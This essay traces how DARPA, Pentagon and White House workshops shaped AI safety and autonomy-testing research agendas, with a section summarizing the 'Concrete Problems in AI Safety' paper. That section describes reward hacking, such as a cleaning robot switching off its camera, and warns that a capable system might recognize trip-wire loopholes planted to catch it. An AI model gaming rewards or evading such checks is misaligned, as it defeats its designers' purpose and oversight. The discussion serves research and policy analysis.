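# How funder-convened workshops have shaped AI safety research agendas, and whether they chose well

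## What these workshops are and what choosing well would mean

A funder-convened workshop is a meeting of invited experts that a funding body holds, pays for or requests to learn what research to support. The experts typically meet for two days, and a few of them then write up the problems they think matter. The result is often a research agenda, a published list of problems for researchers to work on. Months or years later, an agency may issue a solicitation, a formal call for research proposals, on some of those problems. American defense and science agencies have long used such meetings, and in the 2010s and 2020s several of these meetings dealt with the safety of autonomous machines and artificial intelligence.

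Judging such a workshop means asking whether it changed where the money went and whether the problems on its list were the important ones. A workshop can redirect millions of dollars toward a problem that turns out not to matter, or identify an important problem that the funding agency then does nothing about.

### The conveners

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. The government created it in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, to prevent strategic surprise. In the CSIS interview *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's information office, estimated that about 70 percent of the agency's programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomous systems. DARPA contracts out its research and relies on program managers to design the programs, write the solicitations and oversee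 the awards. They usually stay for three to five years.

Other Pentagon offices convene workshops too. The research and engineering office sets technical priorities across the department, and the testing offices figure out how to test whether a new weapon works before troops depend on it.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research, mostly at universities. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and coordinates federal agencies. It has almost no grant money of its own, so its workshops can affect research only through other organizations' budgets.

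The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays the Computing Community Consortium to gather computer scientists, who draft research directions for their field and so advise NSF and others on what to fund. NSF's solicitation for this work, *Research Visioning for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)* (2022), offered $1 million to $2 million a year for a "community proxy" that would identify promising research challenges. *NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning* (Mackoul, 2026) announced that the consortium's grant had been renewed through 2030.

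### Why a funder asks outsiders

Program managers often know less about their subject than the people they will pay. Larry Jackel came to DARPA to apply machine learning to robots but had no direct experience in robotics. He spent the first six months watching field tests and asking questions, as he recalls in *Program Management at DARPA* (2019). *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, by Cheney and Van Atta, explains that the military usually says what it needs and the technical community says what is possible. A program manager has to bring the two together, and a workshop is a quick way to hear from the technical side.

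The agency also needs bidders. DARPA's guide to soliciting proposals (2023) permits the broad agency announcement, its usual form of solicitation, only where officials can expect meaningful proposals with varying approaches. A workshop shows whether enough capable people exist, and it starts them thinking about the problem before the call appears. NSF also had a more political aim, which was for the computing community to "speak with a unified voice." An official can defend a budget more easily with a report from a hundred researchers than with only their own judgment.

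The people who know most about a problem are often the people who would receive the money, and they will rarely conclude that the country needs less research in their own field. William Bonvillian, who co-edited a book on DARPA, says in Idea Machines' *DARPA and Advanced Manufacturing with William Bonvillian* that new program managers often hold one to three workshops, and that the guests include people who may later apply for the funding. DARPA's conflict-of-interest rules forbid an official on loan from Stanford to review a Stanford proposal, but a professor who helped define the topic at a workshop can still bid.

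### From the meeting to the money

*Creating Visions for Computing Research*, the Computing Community Consortium's open call for workshop proposals, gives the most exact public account of how a workshop runs. A handful of researchers first frame a topic in at most six pages. They must describe a problem, argue that progress is possible now, and consider what it would take for a federal agency to build a program around the idea. The consortium then accepts or rejects the topic. At DARPA, an office director may do the framing. In both cases, the framing determines much of the outcome, since experts who come to discuss how to verify neural networks are unlikely to report that verification is the wrong approach.

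The consortium's organizers next draft an invitation list, which a committee of the consortium approves. A typical workshop has up to 50 people. DARPA instead used open applications for AI Forward, its two 2023 workshops on trustworthy AI. Kathleen Fisher, then director of DARPA's information office, explained in the *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023) that a panel of government AI experts picked about 100 people for each meeting. Attendance was limited because the hired facilitators thought they could not manage more people.

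During the discussion, the participants have the most say, although the organizers still control the timetable and the questions. Afterward, a much smaller group writes the report. The consortium allows about six months to plan and hold a workshop and another one to five months for writing, so an agency may wait most of a year for the report.

How useful that text is to a funder depends on whether it contains named problems, meaning entries specific enough that a call for research could fund them and exclude other work. Reports often aren't that specific. *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report Released* (Wright, 2020) lists the findings of three consortium workshops that drew on more than 100 researchers. One finding, "Autonomous systems have a diverse set of vulnerabilities," is true but too general for an official to use to turn down a proposal.

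Participants don't control what happens after the report. At DARPA, a program manager has to turn an idea into a program and then persuade the office director and the agency's director to approve it. In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott, a program manager there from 2017 to 2023, called this selling the program. The program manager may use a workshop's report, borrow one paragraph of it or ignore it. Fisher described the AI Forward papers as "raw material" that program managers could draw on for new programs.

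Once the directors agree, the program manager drafts the solicitation. Lawyers, security staff and others review the draft, the head of contracts approves it, and researchers get at least 45 days to respond. Jackel recalls receiving five to ten times as many proposals as the budget could cover. Only government employees may serve as full reviewers, although outside specialists can comment on the parts they know. The program manager then recommends awards based on the reviews and "independent judgment," and the office director usually checks that the choices fit the agency's needs and that the process was sound. At NSF, by contrast, university professors review the proposals, which gives the research community a second chance to shape the result.

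Not every DARPA program follows this path. Windham's *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* describes the agency's decisions as mostly bottom-up, with leaders naming broad areas and program managers proposing the programs. Cheney and Van Atta found no single process in their nine case studies, and describe strong direction from the top between 2001 and 2008, when Anthony Tether ran the agency. They did not choose their cases at random and relied on one interview for most of them, so their study is better evidence of how programs can begin than of how often they begin each way.

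### What a workshop is not

A study committee also consists of invited experts, but they have to agree on a text. According to the standard notice in the National Academies' *Vaccine Risk Monitoring and Evaluation at the Centers for Disease Control* (2025), a consensus study contains a committee's findings and recommendations, passes independent peer review and represents the institution's position. Workshop proceedings only record what participants said, and the opinions remain their own.

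Federal law gives agencies a reason to prefer the looser format. A group that gives an agency collective advice can count as an advisory committee, which must have a charter, give public notice and, as a rule, hold open meetings. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts gatherings whose attendees "provide individual advice" to an official. It also exempts committees that a non-federal body creates and the executive branch does not actually manage or control. An agency that wants quick advice may therefore collect individual opinions or let an outside organization convene the workshop. The resulting list may look like a consensus even if the attendees never voted on it.

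A request for information is a published set of questions that anyone may answer in writing. It reaches people an organizer wouldn't have thought to invite, but respondents don't hear each other's objections. An agency can also write the agenda itself, based on its staff's judgment or its leaders' orders. Agencies also combine these methods. For example, a program manager may start from a director's general interest, publish a request for information, and then hold a workshop on the replies.

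### Three grades of influence

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what a funder paid for after a workshop and what it would have paid for without one. Nobody can observe the alternative, so anyone assessing influence has to infer it from documents. It helps to separate three grades.

| What the workshop did | What documents would show it |
|---|---|
| It changed what the funder paid for | Plans or budget drafts from before the meeting that lack the topic; a later solicitation that includes it, in terms close to the report's; a program manager's account that traces the idea to the meeting |
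| It gave reasons for a choice the funder had already made | A draft program, speech or budget request on the topic that predates the meeting; a solicitation that cites the report as background and takes its technical topics from elsewhere |
| It recorded what the funder was already paying for | Earlier awards on the same topics, often to the same people; afterwards no new solicitation, or one that renews an existing program |

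One workshop can be graded differently for different entries on its list. Some documents are also stronger evidence than others. A citation in a solicitation is easy to find but shows only that an official knew of the report and thought it worth mentioning. Drafts from before the meeting are much stronger evidence, but agencies seldom publish them.

The National Robotics Initiative shows how much even a good paper trail can establish about a roadmap's influence. In 2009 the Computing Community Consortium published a roadmap for American robotics, based on a long series of discussions among researchers and companies. The government started the initiative two years later. In its solicitation, *National Robotics Initiative (NRI)* (2011), the National Science Foundation offered $40 million to $50 million a year and called the roadmap a "definitive report." Farnam Jahanian, the head of NSF's computing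 directorate, went further and wrote that the initiative "is based on" the roadmap, in a letter reprinted in Gianchandani (2011), *CISE AD Issues Letter to the Community on Robotics Initiative*. The consortium itself claims that the roadmap played a key role in creating the program.

Few workshops have such a direct statement from their funder. Yet the same solicitation lists two other reports as references, one of them a Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems, and President Obama announced the initiative as part of a wider plan for manufacturing jobs. As the program neared its fifth anniversary, *Next Generation Robotics*, by Lynn Parker, Missy Cummings, Daniela Rus and other roboticists, described the consortium's roadmaps as "not directly aligned with the NRI." The evidence firmly supports the middle grade, since officials plainly used the roadmap to justify the program. The highest grade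 is plausible, but establishing it would require showing that NSF was not considering such a program before 2009, or that the roadmap changed the list of topics.

AI Forward is harder to classify for a different reason. Fisher's office had planned to launch two short exploratory projects from the workshops and ended up preparing three, so most of the spending would have happened whatever the participants said. They could change what the projects were about, and perhaps whether there was a third.

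### Five tests of a good choice

Influence is worth having only if the problem deserved the money. A workshop chose well, for a given named problem, if that problem passes five tests:

1. It was real: it occurs, or will occur, in systems that people actually build and use.
2. It was serious: if nobody solved it, people would suffer substantial harm.
3. It was neglected: few others would have worked on it if this funder had not paid.
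4. It was tractable: the people who received the money could make progress on it.
5. It was timely: results could arrive before the decisions or machines they were supposed to improve.

Funders already use parts of this list. Cheney and Van Atta write that a research agency must find problems "both important and also addressable" within a program's time and resources. DARPA's program managers have to answer questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, its director in the 1970s. These include who cares, what is new in the approach, what it will cost and how long it will take. None of them covers who else would pay for the work, but Fisher raised that point in explaining AI Forward, saying that DARPA should put its resources into things that "would not happen without DARPA's investment."

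Neglect is the hardest of the five to judge in AI, because companies spend so much on the field. Turek argues for a separate military effort because industry looks for quick business opportunities and can choose where to use its products, while an adversary may force the military to rely on AI where a mistake kills people. This suggests that some safety problems will go unfunded, though which ones can change when a company finds a customer who wants one solved.

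A problem can pass the first four tests and still fail the last, as in this invented case. Suppose a health agency holds a workshop in 2020 on the programs that tell callers whether to go to hospital. These programs run on thousands of hand-written rules, and the participants point out that some combinations of symptoms match no rule, in which case the program tells the caller to stay at home. Callers have died because of this. The vendors are small, nobody else is paying for a fix, and a competent team could write software that finds every gap in a set of rules. The report and the solicitation take two years, and the research takes three. The team delivers a working tool in 2025, but by then the hospitals have switched to language models, which have no set of rules to search.

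Something similar happened to Elliott, who spent $10 million to $12 million over about four years on older language-processing methods meant to extract causal knowledge for analysts. Foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, then became available. Elliott replaced the older methods with an adapted language model, which did the job as well or better on the first attempt. Elliott thinks the premise was sound when the program began and the mistake was failing to foresee how fast the field would move. That is a fair defense of the program manager, but the money was still largely wasted. Anyone scoring an old list needs to judge separately whether the participants reasoned well from what they knew and whether the problem they chose proved to be the right one.

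### Autonomy safety and alignment

The workshops on AI safety drew on two research communities that began separately. Autonomy safety came out of aerospace, control engineering, robotics and computer science, where engineers wanted to know whether a vehicle, aircraft or weapon would do a specified job without harming anyone it wasn't meant to harm. They use the term "assurance" for evidence that justifies confidence in such a system. One way to get it is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written specification for every input in a stated range. Assurance became harder with learning-enabled systems, whose behavior comes partly from data rather than hand-written code. Turek gives the standard example of a vision system that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a sticker on it.

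Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Work on it grew out of arguments among philosophers and computer scientists about machines that might one day outperform people at most tasks. Its first institutions were small nonprofits, followed by university groups and teams inside AI companies. These researchers saw the specification itself as the problem, because nobody can write down everything people want, and a capable system might pursue something else while appearing to obey. Autonomy researchers got most of their funding from defense and transport sources, while alignment researchers relied largely on philanthropy and company budgets. An agency that invited the researchers it already funded would therefore have met few who worked on alignment. By 2023 the two fields had begun to share vocabulary. Fisher listed "human-AI alignment" among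 the most popular themes at AI Forward, and included under it systems that can recognize a person's intentions and ways for an AI to describe intent formally.

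## The Pentagon's workshops on testing autonomous systems

The Pentagon's workshops on autonomy began because commanders wanted machines that could work without a person steering them, and testers had no accepted way to show that such machines were safe. In a memo of April 19, 2011, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made autonomy one of seven priority areas for science and technology in the budget plan for fiscal years 2013 to 2017. The research and engineering office set up a council for each area. According to the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), the autonomy council held a series of meetings, picked four technical challenges and gave each a working group. One of the four was test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation that it does what its users need.

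The testing problem was already known when these workshops began. A 2010 Air Force study had concluded that engineers could build highly autonomous systems but had no suitable way to certify most of them for use. *UAST Roadmap 1* (2010), a reference document on testing unmanned and autonomous systems, described the technologies that testers would need. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders, recommended new test techniques for autonomy and observed that the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the urgent demands of recent wars. The workshops could still affect which testing problems the department worked on.

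The Air Force Research Laboratory spent a year drawing up an early list of obstacles to certifying autonomous systems. In *Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration*, Clark, Kearns and colleagues set out to sort these obstacles into three to six areas and suggest approaches for each, as input to the Pentagon's research portfolio. In fiscal year 2013 the laboratory's specialists also joined the Pentagon's working group for several workshops on what made autonomy hard to test. Matthew Clark, the study's first author, was one of the working group's three chairs.

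### Why ordinary testing fails

Suppose a tester describes every situation a delivery drone might meet with ten yes-or-no conditions, such as darkness, rain and loss of the satellite signal. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, so ten conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. At one simulation a second, a computer can run them all in 17 minutes. Thirty conditions give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 cases, which would take 34 years.

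A drone with memory requires even more tests. If its next move depends on what it sensed at three successive moments, ten conditions are enough to produce 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 sequences, again about a billion. Running each sequence once wouldn't be enough either, because some autonomous systems respond differently to the same input.

Testers cannot run every case, so for ordinary machines they choose a small set of runs that covers the important combinations, a method called design of experiments. With thirty yes-or-no conditions, eight well-chosen runs can cover all four possible settings of every pair. That is enough if each failure depends on only one or two conditions. But if a failure depends on five conditions, those have 32 possible settings, and eight runs can cover at most eight of them. The Pentagon's working group worried about failures like this, in which several small and apparently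 unimportant factors interact to cause harm, and called them emergent behavior. It concluded that existing statistical methods could not produce an affordable set of tests for software with unpredictable outputs.

Other vehicles also react to the drone. If it swerves, another vehicle may swerve in response, which changes the situation the drone must handle next. In ordinary certification, officials often assume a human operator will cope with whatever the testers missed, but an autonomous machine may have no operator watching, or one who is in contact only now and then.

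Some researchers hoped that mathematics could solve some of these counting problems. The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group met at the Naval Research Laboratory in April 2014 to see whether it could, and its members left with a list of open research challenges.

### What the 2015 strategy proposed

The Pentagon's working group published its strategy in May 2015. It identified four enduring challenges: explosive growth in the number of cases to test, unpredictable environments, emergent behavior, and communication between people and machines. It also identified six gaps in the department's methods and facilities and set five goals for closing them.

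The first goal was to write more precise requirements, such as "stay at least ten meters from any detected person" instead of "avoid people," so that testers would have something to measure. The group wanted tools that would translate restricted English into mathematical statements, which software could check for contradictions and use to generate tests. The second goal was to collect evidence at every stage of design, including proofs about individual components. Each proof would state what must be true of neighboring components and what the component guarantees in return, so that engineers could combine the proofs without analyzing the whole machine at once. The third goal was for testers to record results in standard formats and reuse them at later stages.

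The fourth goal, run-time assurance, departed furthest from ordinary practice. Engineers pair complicated software that they can't fully test, such as a learned flight controller, with a simpler controller that they can test fully. During flight, a monitor predicts whether the complicated software is about to take the aircraft outside its allowed states. If so, the monitor switches to the simple controller, which brings the aircraft back. Testers can then concentrate on the monitor and the simple controller, which have far fewer cases to test. The approach works well for a rule like a minimum altitude, but much less well for a rule against mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier, because the monitor would need to recognize vehicles better than the software it was checking.

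The fifth goal concerned assurance cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers mostly wrote these arguments by hand and could seldom reuse them. The working group wanted standard templates and ways to check that the arguments themselves were valid.

Several of these goals include problems specific enough for a solicitation, such as translating restricted English into mathematical requirements. The four challenges are much less specific. Almost any research on autonomy would qualify as work on "unpredictable environments."

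The group's stated purpose was to align the department's research programs around the five goals. Its members came from twelve military organizations, including the Army, Navy and Air Force research laboratories, so the people choosing the goals included likely recipients of the work. At least one goal described research already under way. Clark and others at the Air Force laboratory had published a study of run-time assurance in 2013, which the strategy cites. For that goal, the group seems to have recorded existing work more than it redirected money.

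### The later workshops and their lists

The Pentagon's office for developmental testing, which covers tests done while a system is still being designed and built, sponsored its own workshops in 2015, 2019 and 2022. The first was meant to identify challenges, and the other two to identify lessons learned and best practices, according to the Pentagon's web page *Autonomous Systems*. The office also pays for a continuing effort to gather such lessons from the military, NASA, industry and universities, and to help individual weapons programs apply them.

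The 2019 and 2022 workshops had a different assignment, so the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is a better match for the 2015 list. The same office issued the guidebook after all three meetings, and it describes two overarching challenges and thirteen specific ones.

The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) held a workshop in January 2021. According to ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), participants thought the greatest challenge was that developers neglected the human element. In February 2026, ARLIS and the university's engineering school used a grant from the Office of Naval Research to hold a related meeting of more than 100 people from government, industry and universities. The University of Maryland (2026) reported some of the gaps they identified.

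| Problem | Department of Defense strategy, 2015 | Department of Defense guidebook, 2025 | University of Maryland workshop, 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many cases to test | Challenge | Challenge: test adequacy and coverage | Panel discussed how much testing is enough | Recurs |
| Unpredictable surroundings | Challenge | Part of an overarching challenge | Keynote on the limits of controlled tests | Recurs |
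| People and machines working together | Challenge and gap | Challenge | Raised as the risk of removing the human | Recurs |
| Requirements and measures nobody can test against | Gap | Challenge | Attendees named missing metrics | Recurs |
| Test facilities and skilled staff | Gap | Two challenges | Attendees named both | Recurs |
| Testing too late in development | Named as a systemic problem | Overarching challenge | Not among the reported gaps | Recurs |
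| Emergent behavior | Challenge | No heading of its own | Not among the reported gaps | Vanished as a separate entry |
| No safety check during operation | Gap | Listed as a method: run-time assurance | Not among the reported gaps | Moved from problem to method |
| Evidence that testers can't reuse | Gap | Listed as methods: assurance cases and evidence gathering across stages | Not among the reported gaps | Moved from problem to method |
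| Data, opaque components, ethics | No separate entry | Three challenges | Not among the reported gaps | New after 2015 |

None of the 2015 entries has been solved. The two that became methods come closest because engineers can now try them, but a recommended method can still fail on a particular aircraft. Emergent behavior no longer has its own heading, but there is no sign that researchers have overcome it, and Pentagon policy still requires testers of autonomous weapons to analyze it.

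The new entries show that the clearest omission from the 2015 list was training data. The working group knew that learning software would be the hardest part to test, yet none of its four challenges or six gaps concerned the data used to train it. Ten years later, the guidebook said that "data problems abound" and listed a separate challenge for components whose inner workings testers can't inspect.

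### What money, tools and rules followed

Guidance is the workshops' clearest product. The Pentagon had scheduled its guidebook for 2024 and published it in September 2025, ten years after the first workshop. The guidebook describes 29 methods and practices and includes a table matching them to the challenges. The Department of War lists the same two people as contacts for the guidebook and for the effort that continues the workshops' goals, so the workshops very probably influenced the guidebook. But the guidebook states that it "is not a directive," so program managers are free to ignore it.

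The Pentagon's binding rules are in its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous verification and realistic testing. Testers must also check that later software changes haven't degraded critical safety features. The department first issued the directive in November 2012, before any of the testing office's workshops, so the workshops did not create it, though they may have helped testers comply with it.

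Some of the tools, such as the guidebook's automated boundary testing, deal directly with the billion-case problem. In this method, software runs a batch of simulations and uses the results to choose the next cases, concentrating on regions where the machine's behavior changes. It then sorts the results into types of behavior, such as completing the mission or hitting an obstacle, and finds neighboring cases that fall into different types. Testers take those borderline cases to the range. A few thousand simulations chosen this way can reveal more than the same number of random ones, if the simulator is accurate where it matters. The method may still miss a failure far from any known boundary.

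The Pentagon also funded research on the subject, though linking that money to the workshops is harder. Laura Freeman of Virginia Tech led the work behind the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), with sponsorship from the Pentagon's operational testing office. A center at North Carolina A&T State University completed the Air Force Research Laboratory's *The Testing, Evaluation, and Control of Heterogeneous Large Scale Systems* (2023), on large groups of autonomous vehicles. DARPA ran its own program, Assured Autonomy. These projects show that researchers in the field could find support, but not that the support depended on a workshop, since the Pentagon had made autonomy a priority before the meetings began.

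### Hard problems or idle lists

One favorable explanation for the recurring entries is that the participants chose problems that were important and very hard. Test coverage supports this explanation, because no research program can reduce a billion cases to a thousand without assuming something about which cases resemble one another, and an autonomous machine may break that assumption. The question of how much testing is enough also has no purely technical answer. The panelists in Maryland agreed that some risk will always remain and that someone must define how much is acceptable.

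Agreement between separate groups is weaker evidence that the workshops chose well than it seems, because the groups were not very independent and may have repeated problems from earlier lists. The Pentagon's working group drew on the 2010 Air Force study, the Defense Science Board and a 2014 study of civil aviation. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, by Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, then gathered challenges that commercial, academic and government researchers had already named.

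The less flattering reading is that people named the problems and then did little about them. The best evidence is the continuing lack of agreed definitions. In 2015 the working group defined autonomy as a set of capabilities for responding to situations that nobody had programmed or anticipated. The guidebook instead based its definition on delegating a task to a machine. In 2026 the University of Maryland attendees listed the lack of agreed definitions of autonomy and AI as a research gap. An organization with the authority and motivation to impose a definition could settle this without a scientific breakthrough.

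Training is similar. The working group identified a shortage of test skills in 2015, and in 2026 attendees were still discussing which skills testers needed. Donald Costello, who helped organize the Maryland workshop, is also setting up a graduate program there that will award its first certificates in 2027. One proposal from the meeting was to define education needs that a graduate program at the university could meet. The need may well be real, but the host obviously stood to benefit if the workshop identified one.

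Progress on early testing has also been slow. The 2015 group wanted most testing done before engineers assembled the finished system. Ten years later, the guidebook reported that for traditional military systems, testers' involvement in setting requirements had "often been minimal," although department policy called for it.

Neither reading accounts for how broadly the entries are worded. No result could remove "unpredictable environments," so it will be on every future list. If the group had written "predict whether a small drone will avoid power lines in fog," a later workshop could have checked whether anyone had done it. Broad entries recur whether or not researchers make progress, so their recurrence is weak evidence for either reading.

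The most plausible explanation is that test coverage and human-machine teamwork kept coming up mainly because they are hard, while definitions, staffing and early testing did so mainly because nobody with enough authority or money fixed them. Working out how much research the 2015 strategy added would take budget records from before and after it, sorted by its five goals.

### The civil aviation study

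NASA faced a similar problem with civilian aircraft and began with a committee study. *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation*, published by the National Research Council in 2014, named eight high-priority research projects, including the behavior of systems that adapt or respond unpredictably, operation without continuous human oversight, and modeling and simulation. The committee listed tasks for each project, some of them quite specific, such as studying how geofencing, which keeps drones inside a set area, could support flights in preapproved airspace. It also warned that early enthusiasts for such technology tend toward "intellectual hyperinflation" and underestimate its costs.

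Two years later, *ARMD Strategic Thrust 6* (Ballin, 2016) presented the plan of NASA's aeronautics directorate. It lists the study first among its seven reference documents, and one slide connects NASA's research themes to three projects that the committee considered especially suitable for the agency: modeling and simulation, nontraditional methods, and safety and efficiency. NASA clearly used the study to organize and justify its program. But the plan also drew on six other documents, including the Defense Science Board's report, so it is difficult to tell what the study changed.

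NASA also made the list longer, turning the eight projects and the other sources into five themes containing 30 research challenges. Most of these would have justified a separate program each, and a manager would still have to decide which to leave out. However, NASA did date its predictions. Ballin projected that by 2025 drones would avoid collisions with aircraft, terrain and buildings without human help, and that onboard systems would be able to take control of an aircraft to prevent an accident. A reviewer can check those predictions against the aircraft now flying, but can't do the same for a challenge called "emergent behavior."

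## The 2016 White House workshop on safety and control

Unlike the Pentagon's testers, who knew which machines worried them, the White House officials who took up AI safety in 2016 first had to decide which kinds of AI and which kinds of harm they meant. "AI safety" could cover a self-driving car that misreads a road sign, or a future machine more intelligent than the people in charge of it.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) co-hosted five public workshops on AI between May and July, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the report that followed them. The workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh covered accidents and control, while the other four dealt with law, social benefits and economic effects.

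In Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organizers gave the example of a self-driving vehicle getting past road construction on a rainy night. They added that the problem gets harder if the vehicle keeps learning, and harder still if it has to deal with learning machines that someone else built. They did not mention machines more capable than people. They also wrote that many technical leaders saw confidence in safety as the main limit on using AI. This framing suited engineers who wanted to put machines into service soon.

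### Two days in Pittsburgh

Carnegie Mellon held a technical workshop on June 27 and the public one on June 28. The university's Science of Security Lablet co-sponsored the first day, and OSTP co-sponsored the second. The first day had fewer talks but was not strictly closed. In *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*, the organizer, Scherlis (2016), offered short speaking slots to people who submitted white papers and planned to use the day's discussions to inform the public event. In *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, Spice (2016) announced 17 technical experts for the second day.

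The speakers on June 27 included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Dario Amodei of Google Brain, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Robert Rahmer came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists the public program, which included IARPA director Jason Matheny, Jeannette Wing of Microsoft, and John Launchbury, who ran DARPA's information office. Kathleen Fisher, who later ran the same office, spoke as a researcher from Tufts University.

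The four sessions on the public day covered applications, algorithms, mathematical reasoning and safety engineering, and none had a title about future systems. One attendee published notes on both days but focused on points relevant to long-term risk, so the notes make that subject look more prominent than it was. Even so, the attendee described most of the talks as dealing with verification and reliability in the kinds of system people were already building.

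Several speakers worried about how to check such systems. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, said an AI system has too many possible behaviors to verify easily, the same difficulty the Pentagon's testers had met. Sarah Loos of Google added that proving a system safe can take enormous amounts of computing. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon pointed out that ordinary testing before release does not work for a system that learns.

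Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), were more concerned about events that designers had left out of a system's model. They suggested running several different models side by side and investigating a problem if any of them detected it. Matheny wanted systems that people could audit and that could handle rare, high-stakes cases with little data. Launchbury wanted AI that could explain its decisions. The difficulty of writing down the right goal came up in many talks.

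Mallah went furthest beyond existing machines, arguing that even a slight mismatch between an AI's values and people's could do great damage, and that verification should extend to systems that modify themselves. Nobody asked about these ideas in the panel that followed. Horvitz called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the elephant in the room, to some amusement. Amodei took a middle position, saying that long-term dangers were extreme cases of ordinary accidents, that it was too early to work on them directly, and that the best preparation was to make current systems safe.

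Moore and the National Security Council's Andrew Grotto were also worried about the future of AI research. Moore feared that accidents in the next year or two would turn the public against the field, and Grotto drew a parallel with Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops. People who fear a backlash have a good reason to work on preventing the next accident, but also a reason to avoid talking about machines that escape control, however likely they think that is.

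### Five problems from outside the workshop

That same month, Amodei, Olah and four co-authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed their own scope for safety research in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which did not come out of a funder's meeting. They defined an accident as a case where designers have one objective in mind but the system they deploy produces harmful, unexpected results. They set aside scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision," but chose five problems that they expected to matter more as AI improved. They illustrated each problem with a robot that cleans an office.

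A negative side effect is damage to something the designer didn't mention. If a robot earns points only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase in its way. One simple fix is to take away points in proportion to how much the room has changed from its starting state. But then the robot has a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. A better penalty compares what will happen under the robot's plan with what would happen if the robot did nothing. Even "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

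Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. A robot rewarded for using bleach, because it uses more bleach when it cleans more, may pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues suggested planting loopholes as trip wires, so that developers would find out when a system exploited one. They warned that a capable enough system might recognize the trap.

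Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when a proper evaluation is impractical to repeat often. A person could judge a cleaning robot's work well by spending hours inspecting the office, but nobody can do that after every training run. The robot therefore has to learn from signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and work out when those signs are misleading. In one proposed experiment, a program sees its reward in only 10 percent of practice runs, and researchers measure whether it learns nearly as fast as one that sees the reward every time.

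Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without making disastrous mistakes. A cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can write a rule for each danger they foresee. This works for a helicopter that must not hit the ground, but probably not for software that runs a power grid. Engineers can also let a machine experiment only where it can recover from mistakes, as a drone can when it is flying high above the ground.

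Robustness to distributional shift means behaving well in conditions unlike the training data, or at least recognizing them. A cleaning robot trained in factories may use harsh chemicals in an office. One partial remedy is to weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is how common that kind of input was in training and p\*(x) is how common it will be in use. Suppose 10 percent of a car's training images show rain, but half the images it sees in a new city will show rain. Each rainy training image then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each dry one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times. The method assumes that the right response to an image is the same in both places, which nobody can check without labeled images from the new city. Weighting also can't help if the training set contains no rainy images.

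These entries are much closer to named problems than anything in the Pentagon's 2015 list of challenges. Each came with suggested experiments that a program manager could have built a solicitation around. Researchers later made some progress. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes simulated environments that test whether a program can reach its destination without doing anything irreversible, and a method that avoids some side effects by treating the designer's stated reward as incomplete.

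The definition of an accident also narrows the scope. It sorts failures by where the technical design went wrong, which directs attention to designers and away from people such as a hospital manager who buys software designed for adults and uses it on children. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and examined aspects of those cases that such frameworks do not adequately address.

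### From the workshop to the federal plan

The White House published the report on the workshops in October 2016. That month it also published the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which set priorities for federally funded research.

The workshop clearly influenced the public report. The National Science and Technology Council quoted the five cleaning-robot examples in full and noted that several speakers had mentioned the paper. It also presented Moore's case for extensive testing and described a common theme of the meeting, the need to connect AI with the older field of safety engineering. That theme led to one of the report's 23 recommendations, that AI and safety professionals work together toward "a mature field of AI safety engineering." The recommendation was addressed to those professionals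 and their societies, but it came with no money. Another recommendation was that the government prioritize basic and long-term AI research, but it did not single out safety.

The research plan matters more for judging the workshop's influence because it was meant to guide spending, but the evidence that the workshop shaped it is weaker. Officials ordered the plan on June 15, thirteen days before the public workshop. Its fourth strategy, "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems," opens with four challenges: complex and uncertain environments, emergent behavior, goals that don't match what programmers intended, and interactions between people and machines. The National Science and Technology Council credited this list to a March 2015 presentation on the Pentagon's autonomy roadmap. All but the mismatched goals resemble items on the Pentagon working group's own list, so a large part of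 the plan's account of AI safety came from the earlier meetings on testing autonomous systems.

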